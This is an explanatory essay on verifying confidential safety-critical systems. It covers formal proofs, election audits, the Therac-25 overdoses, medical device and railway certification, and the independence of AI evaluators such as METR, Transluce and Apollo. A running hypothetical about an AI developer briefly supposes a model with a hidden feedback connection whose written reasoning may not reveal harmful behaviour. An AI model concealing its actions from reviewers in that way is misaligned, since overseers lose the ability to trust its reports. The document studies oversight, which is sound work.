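Suppose a program adds up a list of ten numbers, and the recipient requires that it never read memory outside the list. The proof shows that the counter starts at 1, rises by 1 each time and stops after 10, so every read falls within the list. Finding such a proof for a long program can be very hard, but a small checker can confirm each step. If the developer changed the program so that it read outside the list, the checker would reject the proof.

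The recipient still needs the compiled program, but not the source code or design documents. A developer unwilling to share even that could, in principle, give a zero-knowledge proof that the program it has committed to comes with a valid safety proof.

Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work to write, but AI is changing this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The fictional developer could try the same method on the program that runs its network. The rule against hidden feedback restricts where data can go, and a successful proof that the program follows this rule would rule out the connection without a reviewer reading the source code.

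### Which safety properties are precise enough

Some properties of neural networks themselves can also be proved. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved that whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower, a particular output stayed below a fixed limit. The proof covered every combination of inputs in that range, which testing could not do.

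A language model is vastly larger, but the main obstacle may be defining what to prove. Engineers can write "far away and much slower" as ranges of numbers, but nobody knows how to do that for "a question from someone who wants to make nerve gas." The same answer may help a doctor treat a poisoning and help a poisoner avoid detection. A developer could prove that its software never prints certain chemical names, but the model might still describe the chemicals in other words.

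Critics conclude that nobody can prove the safety properties people care about most. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a related point about ordinary software in *The proof is in the spec*. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the right specification and assumptions. A proof would not have caught the mistaken requirement in the thrust reverser example.

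In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed using formal methods to prove that an AI system is safe relative to a mathematical model of the world, which experts could inspect and improve. This looks plausible for a system that controls a power grid, because engineers already have good models of power grids. For a public chatbot, the model would have to predict what millions of people might do with its answers, and no proof could show that those predictions were right.

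The objection is therefore strong against broad claims that a model is harmless, but much weaker when the harm requires a route that someone can block. "This agent can't spend more than £100 a day" is a precise claim, and the proof needs to cover only the payment software, however the model behaves. For the fictional developer, the absence of a hidden connection is precise enough to prove, but the honesty of the written reasoning is not, and neither is P2, which depends partly on human readers.

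### Making the outcome checkable

Voting experts found a way to avoid some of these questions. Many American voting machines ran secret software, and testing could not show that it was free of errors or tampering. In 2006 Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed that voting systems should have *software independence*, meaning that an undetected error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. A touchscreen machine that keeps only an electronic count fails this requirement. A machine that counts paper ballots can meet it if voters check their ballots, and officials guard the ballots and compare enough of them with the count.

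Suppose a machine counts 100,000 ballots and reports that one candidate won by 55% to 45%. If that candidate did not really win, the machine must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. Officials can test the result without reading the machine's code by drawing 60 paper ballots at random and comparing each with the machine's record of it. If the result were wrong, the chance that all 60 matched would be less than 5%.

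FlashProve's developers used a similar idea. Constantin reports that because Claude helped build the system and its choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs that a program called Lean can check. An error by Claude can't make Lean accept a false proof unless Lean has a flaw. But people still have to confirm that the theorems describe the software in use. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match. Reviewers faced a similar problem when they tried to match Huawei's source code to its products.

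The same approach could make P1 unnecessary for some uses of the fictional developer's model. If the model pays a company's bills, accountants can check a random sample of payments against the invoices and bank records without examining the model's reasoning. This works less well for medical advice, which a patient may have no practical way to check. It also comes too late for harms that can't be corrected the way a recount corrects an election result, such as someone reading a nerve gas recipe.

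## How medical device software is certified on confidential files

Radiotherapy patients can't read the machine's software or check the dose themselves, so they rely on others to do it. The manufacturer files its design documents with a regulator or private certifier, who reviews them in confidence, and patients see at most a certificate or a short summary. In the 1980s, hospitals bought a radiotherapy machine before any regulator had looked closely at its software. The accidents that followed are still the standard example of why someone outside the company should examine the software.

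### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, killing at least three of them. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which the Canadian government owned, made the machine. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records. Their account of how AECL wrote the software has gaps because the company treated the design as its property and because, as Leveson later noted in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents.

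The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the usual current at a target, which a turntable first had to move into place. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the beam could hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software instead.

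In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. It gave no justification for the number and left programming errors out of the analysis because it believed testing had reduced them. A manager later told hospitals that the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 1 in 900 hours.

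After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. The company told hospitals that its repair had improved safety "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns that December, the hospital's physicist trusted this figure and did not believe the machine had given an overdose. AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

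The hospitals had little evidence with which to challenge these assurances, because they did not know about each other's accidents and the machine kept no record of what its software had done. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a dose that was far too low. The operator pressed the key to continue. Her patient, who should have received 180 rads, may have received 25,000, and he died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. The hospital began using the machine again on 7 April, and four days later it fatally injured a second man.

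This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and moved on, all within eight seconds. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it missed most changes an operator made in that time. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and apparently no part compared the two. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast the operator had to type.

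The Therac-20's software contained the same error. New students at the University of Chicago kept blowing the machine's fuses because they edited their entries in unusual ways, but its independent circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt.

A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima in January 1987. The software added one to a counter on each pass through a setup routine, and it checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position. A tester who pressed the button at random moments would have needed about 1,200 attempts for a 99% chance of hitting the fault. A reviewer with the source code could have found it by asking what happens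 after the counter reaches 255.

### What the regulator demanded

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let AECL sell the Therac-25 without full approval, provided AECL showed that the machine was about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department, and American hospitals had no legal duty to report such injuries until the law changed in 1990.

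In May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective and ordered AECL to propose corrections. It also rejected AECL's first warning to hospitals, which told them to disable the key for editing entries but did not describe the danger. In July it asked for revised requirements, a test plan, a description of how AECL developed software, and an analysis of how the changes would affect the rest of the program. AECL answered in September without a test plan and admitted that no single plan or test report existed for the software.

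By December the FDA was also asking for rigorous tests after every software change, checks that each copy was exact, and error messages that operators could understand. After the second Yakima accident, it had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and it demanded a hardware lock on the turntable. The head of the responsible division wrote in an internal memo that it was "impossible" for the agency to find all the ways the software might fail. AECL revised its plan five times before the FDA was satisfied.

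The FDA also required an independent safety analysis, and AECL hired a consultant to inspect the code for the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no faulty paths in the code that controlled the beam's energy and spread, but the code was too complex, and the time too short, for the inspection to provide high confidence in those functions. AECL therefore added hardware locks for both. Access to the source code was not enough to establish that the software was safe, but it helped AECL decide where to add protection that did not depend on the software.

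Hospitals never got that access. At a meeting in March 1987, they asked for the source code and an independent evaluation. AECL's representative refused to provide the code and said that an independent evaluation "might not be possible". He also claimed that two outside experts had already reviewed the software, but could not name them.

### Safety classes and documentation levels

Most manufacturers follow IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software published in 2006 and substantially revised in 2015. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, and the class determines which design records the manufacturer must keep.

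| Class | Harm if the software fails, allowing for protections outside it | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Plans, requirements, system tests, known problems |
| B | An injury that is not serious | Also the architecture, and tests of the parts and how they work together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design for each unit of the software |

When choosing a class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, so AECL's figure of 1 in 100 billion would not have justified a lower class. A reliable barrier outside the software can lower the class. The Therac-20's circuits might have done so, but the Therac-25 would clearly have belonged in Class C.

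In the United States, a manufacturer applying to sell a device follows the FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which replaced guidance from 2005. *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023), by the consultancy Innolitics, explains that the FDA reduced three "levels of concern" to two documentation levels and embraced the IEC 62304 standard.

*Basic documentation* includes a description of the software, an analysis of its risks, its requirements, a diagram of its architecture, the system tests and a list of known bugs. *Enhanced documentation* adds the detailed design and the tests of individual units and of how they fit together. It applies when a failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. Unlike IEC 62304, the FDA judges this risk before counting any protections, so even a machine with the Therac-20's circuits would need the enhanced file.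 The manufacturer proposes the level and must justify it, according to *FDA revamps device software premarket submissions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA reported that some commenters on the draft guidance wanted more flexibility in choosing a level, to reduce the paperwork.

Neither level routinely includes the source code, so a reviewer normally can't compare the architecture diagram with the code. The same is true at the lower levels of the Common Criteria. The FDA can ask for more, and it can send investigators to the company.

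Those investigators gained access to more records in February 2026, when a new quality system rule took effect. The rule adopts ISO 13485, an international standard for how device companies manage quality. It also ended an exemption that had kept internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews out of routine inspections. The FDA had created the exemption because it believed companies would audit themselves more frankly if inspectors did not read the results.

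### Europe's private certifiers

In the European Union, private companies called *notified bodies* do most of the reviewing. National authorities approve them, and a manufacturer chooses one and pays it. The manufacturer can't apply to two at once for the same assessment, which makes it harder to seek out the most lenient reviewer. Under the Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since 2021, most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients needs a notified body's certificate.

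The notified body audits the company's quality system and reads its technical files. It examines the file for every device in the highest risk class but only a sample of the files for devices in the middle classes. A certified device carries the CE mark and the notified body's number. The public can read a summary of the safety evidence only for implants and highest-class devices, so for most medical software a patient could find only the mark and the certificate.

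After the first certificate, auditors return at least once a year. They must also visit unannounced at least once every five years. European authorities tightened this practice after the French company PIP hid its use of cheap industrial silicone from its certifier. On an unannounced visit to a software company, auditors could compare the version on sale with the approved one, or check whether engineers had investigated recent complaints, before anyone could change the records.

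Many of these checks may soon become rarer. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the rules, after an evaluation found that they had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays for patients (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). Notified bodies had too little capacity, and the EU had already extended the deadlines for moving to the current rules several times, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision*. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), written on behalf of doctors who use such devices, also calls certification too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software.

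Certificates now last at most five years. Under the European Commission's proposal, most would have no expiry date, though the notified body would still carry out periodic reviews, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*. Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR Reform Proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026) reports that regular audits could take place every two years where justified, and that notified bodies would read fewer technical files. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) says unannounced audits would happen only "for cause". The Commission would also remove medical devices from the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, Medical Device Network reports.

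Some of these changes may reduce safety very little. Manufacturers and others complained that reading a sample of files every year created work without obvious safety gains, according to Osborne Clarke. The change to unannounced audits is harder to defend, because a surprise visit can uncover a problem that nobody suspected, while a visit for cause happens only if the notified body already suspects something. Notified bodies would need good information about accidents and complaints to know where to look, and they do not yet have all of it. In 2026 a trade group asked the authorities to let notified bodies use Eudamed, the EU's device database, for this purpose, according to RAPS's *Notified bodies call for access to Eudamed*.

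On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee backed most of the proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In its response the same day, *EU-Gesundheitsausschuss lässt Chance für mehr Patientensicherheit ungenutzt*, the German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks and the exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks and so have a financial interest in keeping them, but the point about surprise visits does not depend on who makes it.

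### What public summaries leave out

In the United States, the FDA posts a summary for most of the AI-enabled devices it clears, and the manufacturer usually writes it. Several teams have counted what these summaries omit.

In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues examined the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved from 2015 to 2020. Of these summaries, 59 (45%) omitted the number of cases in the evaluation, and 93 (72%) did not report an evaluation at more than one site. Wu and colleagues also trained models on X-rays from single hospitals to detect collapsed lungs. The models did substantially worse on X-rays from other hospitals, a drop that an evaluation at one site could miss.

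Later counts covered more devices and found similar gaps. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) looked at 692 devices and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the study, while 81.6% did not give their ages. John Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 691 devices and found that 46.7% of the summaries gave no study design, 53.3% gave no training sample size and 95.5% gave no demographic information. Both teams studied devices cleared up to 2023, so their samples largely overlap and the second study does little to confirm the first.

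These figures describe the summaries, and the confidential files may be much better. The FDA may have read a careful breakdown by age and hospital that the manufacturer left out of its summary, or it may never have received one. A doctor deciding whether to use the device on an 85-year-old can't tell which, and an outside researcher can't tell whether the FDA's reviewers overlooked a problem.

### Changing a device after approval

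A reviewer's approval normally applies to one version of a device, and a significant change to the software can require a new application. This is awkward for machine learning because a manufacturer may want to retrain its model whenever it collects more data. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes planned changes to the device. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

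A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the company intends to make. The second explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the changes might affect one another. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps the same intended use.

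Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans and catches 92% of cases. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner. The company would release an update only if it caught at least 92% of bleeds on a separate set of scans and raised no more false alarms than before. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would need to submit a new application.

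The test in the plan has to be hard to pass by luck. If a retrained model that is worse has a 5% chance of passing, and the company tries 20 such models on fresh sets of scans, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A reviewer should therefore check how many attempts the plan allows and whether the company must report the failures. If the company reuses one set of scans, it may also gradually tune its model to that set.

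Europe may adopt the same idea. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that, under the Commission's proposal, a manufacturer could agree on a plan with a notified body and then make the specified changes without prior notice.

For the fictional AI developer, a plan could help support premise P3, that the model tested is the model in use. The plan could allow retraining on new text but require a new review of any change to how data moves between layers, which would cover the hidden connection. The release test would be much harder to write than the brain scanner's, because the scanner has one task and a score that measures it, while a chatbot has thousands of uses, and an update that improves one may damage another.

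### Does confidentiality help the reviewer?

Manufacturers argue that they can be frank with a regulator because rivals and lawyers won't read the file. Leveson and Turner did find that fear of lawsuits and lost business makes it hard to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes. A regulator can legally demand a document, but it has to know the document exists, and a company that expects publication may stop writing down its doubts. The old exemption for internal audits rested on the same reasoning.

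AECL's conduct counts against relying on confidentiality alone. It could send documents to the FDA that it refused to show hospitals, yet for months it did not supply the test plan the FDA had asked for. It began to produce detailed plans only as the FDA kept refusing to approve its corrections. This one case predates the present rules, and other companies may have been more open. But it suggests that confidentiality makes disclosure easier, while the main reason to disclose comes from a regulator's power to keep a product off the market.

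The opposing argument is that secrecy prevents outsiders from catching the reviewer's mistakes. Outsiders can sometimes test a reviewer without seeing any files, as journalists did when they offered European certifiers a fake hip implant, but such a test doesn't show whether a particular approval was sound. Hospital physicists tracked down the Therac-25's typing fault, first on that machine and then on the Therac-20. They didn't have the source code, but they had the machines, the operators and, eventually, news of the accidents elsewhere.

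The hospitals had most needed that news. The staff in Yakima might have suspected the machine much sooner if they had known about the burns in Marietta and Hamilton, or that AECL had never reproduced the switch fault behind its claim of a 100,000-fold improvement. AECL could have published those facts without revealing any of its code to rivals. The source code might have helped too, but few hospitals had the time or staff for a full safety assessment. One Canadian physicist proposed that an independent panel assess each new type of machine for all of them.

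Leveson and Turner cited a US Air Force rule that required contractors to give the users of a space system a report on its hazards, safety tests and past accidents. They thought the full Air Force programme was impractical for commercial products, but suggested that governments might require manufacturers to give users similar information. If every company had to do so, none would lose business by being the only one to admit its failures.

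There is therefore a strong case for keeping source code and detailed designs confidential, but a much weaker one for accident reports, test results and a product's known limits. The fictional AI developer could keep its network secret and still publish every known case in which its model did something harmful that the written reasoning had not revealed. Other users could then look for the same failure, and anyone could ask the reviewer why it had accepted P1.

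## What makes a reviewer independent

Those who rely on a reviewer's verdict seldom see the files behind it, so they need to know whether the reviewer was free to look for problems and report them. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a standard for software verification and validation, divides this independence into three kinds (IEEE, 2005).

*Technical independence* means that the reviewers did not help develop the system and use their own methods to work out how it behaves. In the case of the fictional AI developer, they would trace the data through the source code to look for a hidden feedback connection, instead of only reading the developer's analysis. *Managerial independence* means that the reviewers choose what to examine and what to report. If they found no hidden connection in the network's code, they could examine the software around it without asking permission. *Financial independence*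 means that the developer doesn't control the reviewers' budget, so it can't cut off funding to stop them from examining a file that might reveal a problem.

A review can have two of these and lack the third. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude with tasks it designed itself, and its founder, Barnes, writes that it has never accepted payment from leading developers for running evaluations. But according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, so it lacked managerial independence. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and it asked people not to describe these pilot evaluations as audits.

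By contrast, the Huawei centre in Britain lacked financial independence, because Huawei owned it and paid for it.

### Degrees of independence

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, defines three levels of independence between an assessor and the people who did the work. An *independent person* had no part in the work and no responsibility for it, but may work in the same office. An *independent department* is a separate part of the same company. An *independent organisation* has its own management and resources. The minimum level required rises with the harm a failure could cause.

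| Worst consequence of a failure | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | A person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | A person, or a department if the design is new or complex |
| Several deaths | A department, or an organisation if the design is new or complex |
| Very many deaths | An organisation |

For software design, the required degree of independence similarly depends on the *safety integrity level* (SIL), which runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4. SIL 4, the most demanding level, always requires an independent organisation.

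By this standard, a claim that a chatbot will not help anyone make nerve gas would need an assessor from outside the developer, however honest the developer's own safety team was. But the scale measures only organisational separation. A separate company could still earn all its income from the developer or examine only what the developer chose to show it.

### Who may check railway software

European railways use both degrees of independence and rules about who does which job. EN 50716, which replaced an older standard in 2023, covers railway software, and EN 50129 covers the safety of electronic signalling systems. Railway software might, for example, have to hold trains to 30 km/h near a level crossing, where a road or path crosses the track.

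| Role | Task in the example | Restriction at SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Decides how the software stores the limit and sends it to trains | Can't verify or validate the design |
| Verifier | Checks that each stage of the work matches the one before, such as the code and the design | Can't be the designer or programmer |
| Validator | Tests whether the finished software meets its requirements | Normally a different person from the verifier, and never answers to the project manager |
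| Assessor | Judges whether all the evidence supports the claimed level of safety | Stands outside the project, and normally outside the supplier |

The restriction on the validator matters because a project manager has a deadline. The rules are looser at SIL 1 and SIL 2, where one person may both verify and validate. The safety authority can also allow an assessor who works for the supplier or the customer.

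In Britain the assessor is usually called an *independent safety assessor*. The assessor reads the safety plan, hazard list, requirements, test reports and safety case, and may question engineers or watch tests. The assessor grades problems by seriousness and follows each one until the supplier has answered it, then signs a report on whether the evidence supports the safety case. The railway company still decides whether to accept the system.

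The European Union's Regulation 402/2013 applies more widely, to any significant change to a railway, including changes to working practices. The company proposing the change must identify the hazards and show that it controls each one. It can show this by following an accepted code of practice, by comparing the change with a similar system already in safe use, or by estimating the risk directly. An accredited or officially recognised *assessment body* then judges whether the company followed this process properly and whether the results are sound.

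The assessment body's report does not bind the company, which may disagree with parts of the report if it records its reasons. The company also signs the final declaration that the hazards are under control. Unless the law names an assessment body, the company chooses its own, much as a medical device maker chooses its certifier. Europe relies on accreditation to limit that choice.

### The Cambrian line

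The signalling on the Cambrian lines in Wales entered service in 2011, before that regulation, but went through a similar independent assessment. A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train its permitted speed by radio, which the driver reads on a screen. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the temporary speed limits that should have applied near seven level crossings. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported that the screen was wrong. Nobody was hurt, but anyone using the crossing would have had much less warning of the train.

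*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a computer that sent speed limits to trains but lost the temporary ones whenever it restarted, 10 to 12 times a year. A second computer then had to send them again. The line needed SIL 4 protection against excessive speed, but the second computer met only SIL 2, so its supplier, Ansaldo STS, added a human check. After each restart, a signaller compared the limits on a screen with a printed list before letting trains run.

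The check could work only if the screen showed the limits the first computer actually held. But the same part of the second computer's program both sent the limits to the first computer and updated the screen. On the evening of 19 October that part failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The limits never reached the first computer, but the screen kept showing the old ones in green, as if nothing were wrong.

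To illustrate how much this weakened the protection with invented numbers, suppose the limits fail to load and the screen is wrong after 1 restart in 1,000 each. At 11 restarts a year, the two failures would coincide about once in 90,000 years if they were unrelated, but about once in 90 years if one fault caused both.

Ansaldo STS never wrote down that the information for the screen must take a separate route. Its engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and RAIB concluded that the company's programmers in Spain probably did not know that the separation mattered. The test of the screen did not cover this kind of failure. So little of the original design work survived that Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo STS, had to reverse-engineer its own product for the investigators. Nobody could confirm that the database was corrupt, because staff had deleted it while restoring the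 service.

Ansaldo STS also had no *generic product safety case* for the second computer, although the standards called for one to show that a reusable product meets its safety target. It based its argument instead on a version intended for the high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg, and analysed only the differences. The safety report stated that the French version met its requirements, without mentioning that engineers were still working on it. They later changed the French system so that it kept its temporary limits through a restart, which happened to remove the danger in France. The Welsh system kept the old design because Ansaldo STS believed that the signallers' check was enough.

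The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, nearly exposed the gap. It had seen no full independent assessment of the French version and asked to see one, giving the issue its most serious grade. Ansaldo STS replied that the French railway company SNCF had not required a product safety case, and sent SNCF's comments on a safety document for the whole French signalling system. Five of the comments concerned the second computer, and Ansaldo STS had resolved them all. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed its query before the French line opened with the new system.

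RAIB noted that the assessor could have asked for more evidence, or left the query open so that Network Rail, which owns the line, might investigate. But Network Rail had not asked the assessor to examine the second computer's requirements critically, and probably lacked the experience to do so itself. Another body checked the system against European technical rules, but it did not have to look at that computer in detail because the rules did not cover it.

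Lloyd's Register Rail was a separate organisation, which is the highest degree of independence in IEC 61508, and RAIB reported no pressure on it from the supplier. The weaknesses in its assessment were technical and managerial. It relied on another party's review of the crucial point instead of doing its own analysis, and its instructions left out the document with the missing requirement. Those instructions came from the customer, so a reviewer's independence from the developer doesn't guarantee a wide enough scope. A more thorough assessor might still have missed the fault, as Ansaldo STS's own engineers did.

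The assessor's successor, Ricardo, told RAIB that it now looks more systematically for unstated assumptions and for evidence that each safety requirement has been met. RAIB also recommended a clear procedure for customers buying such software, and a technical fix so that signallers on the Cambrian lines would no longer have to check the reloaded limits. Stewart (2023), writing for the rail regulator, reported the first recommendation closed in March 2023. Stewart (2024) reported the second closed a year later, more than six years after the trains ran without their limits.

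### Who pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the rail rules. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September 2026 calls for independent assessments but doesn't define independence. Desai (2026) points this out in *Schellman CEO*, though Desai's firm sells such assessments and would probably gain from a strict definition.

Developers have therefore written their own criteria. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise in assessing leading models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. By October 2026 Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others.

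METR has one of the strictest funding policies. It relies mainly on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of leading developers. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models for free. Free use of a model under review mostly saves the reviewer an expense. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, where they are closer to a subsidy. If a developer withdrew them after a critical report, METR would have to pay for that work or give some of it up.

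Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, accepts more. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. It owns no shares in developers, and staff with a significant financial interest in a developer can't evaluate that developer's systems.

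Those donors' wealth may still depend heavily on the companies that Transluce evaluates. An evaluator that lost 32% of its income after a harsh report would probably have to lay off staff. The risk depends partly on the number of donors, since one large donor could threaten to stop giving much more easily than fifty small ones could. Some employees may also give because they want their employer to face tougher scrutiny. The policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so neither figure would include a donation from someone who had left the week before with a large shareholding.

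Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. Charging fees gives the evaluator a steadier income than donations might, and the relationship is easy to understand. But a fixed fee can influence a reviewer who hopes for another contract, and there is evidence from other industries that reviewers soften their findings for paying clients.

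The sums may become much larger. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

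Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help businesses adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, an association of evaluators published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and that their funding should continue even if their findings are unflattering. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. The Forum's members compete with consultancies for this work, but their objection is reasonable, because a report that damaged Claude's reputation could cost Accenture sales.

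A pooled fund would address some of these problems. If every leading developer paid a fixed share of its revenue into the fund, and an outside board assigned the reviews, no developer could punish a reviewer by withholding the reviewer's fee. But the board would need protection from the developers, and the reviewers would still need access that only the developers could give.

### Who chooses the evaluator and sets the scope

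Letting developers choose their reviewers can bias the results even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a system is borderline, and each of five competent firms has a 30% chance of approving it. A developer that picks one firm at random gets approval 30% of the time. If it can learn all five firms' views first and hire the most favourable, it gets approval 83% of the time. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this. The Forum's letter asks developers to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make a lenient reviewer easier to spot.

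Reviewers also need control over what they examine and publish. In late 2025 this freedom varied widely between developers, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Google DeepMind paid its outside evaluators and let them choose their methods, but it did not name them, and its own staff rated the severity of their findings and wrote the reports. OpenAI let evaluators publish their own reports on unreleased models after reviewing the reports, but it had the final say over the excerpts in its own safety documents. The Chinese developer Z.ai let evaluators publish without its approval once a model was released.

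Anthropic's embedded assessment gives METR more freedom than it had in the early pilots. METR will publish its own results. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company may redact sensitive material but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. But the company supplies the six METR employees with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This makes METR operationally dependent on Anthropic to some extent, which Anthropic advises against in its own criteria, though some dependence is hard to avoid when the evidence must stay inside the company.

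A stronger objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is true of any voluntary review. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. The three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012 don't directly cover social ties. Rules for financial auditors restrict some personal relationships, and Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw if the same rules applied to it.

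The Forum has its own standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's policy follows. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve members have close ties to AI companies through their funders and former employees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in the standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the developer and pending offers from it, donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and evaluators may still worry about future access. Stricter disclosure could close the first two gaps fairly easily, but the worry about access would remain as long as developers decide whom to invite back.

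### Whether independence costs expertise

Critics of strict rules reply that the people who best understand the leading models have mostly worked for the companies that build them. Excluding anyone who has worked for a developer, owned its shares or made friends there may leave few qualified reviewers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Barnes writes that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to compete with developers for staff.

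The objection is strong because expertise is part of technical independence. A reviewer who can't analyse a system has to accept the developer's analysis, even if the reviewer is financially independent. The Cambrian case supports this, since Network Rail had every reason to want safe signalling but probably did not know enough to find the missing requirement.

A common compromise is a *cooling-off period*, a wait before someone can move between a developer and a reviewer. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions. It would work better for people leaving a reviewer, because it would make a job offer from the developer less tempting during a review. For people leaving a developer, a long wait could make their knowledge obsolete. Someone who left at the end of 2024 and waited two years would never have worked on the models developers were building in late 2026. A shorter wait, combined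 with a ban on reviewing one's own past work and a requirement to sell shares, would keep more of their knowledge current.

Reviewers can answer some questions without being former insiders. NASA reports that outside reviewers with new methods found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station that its best engineers had missed. NASA has an interest in defending its own independent verification and validation programme, but the claim is plausible because people who build a system tend to share assumptions about it. At Ansaldo STS, for example, the people who knew the system best believed that the signallers' screen was reliable.

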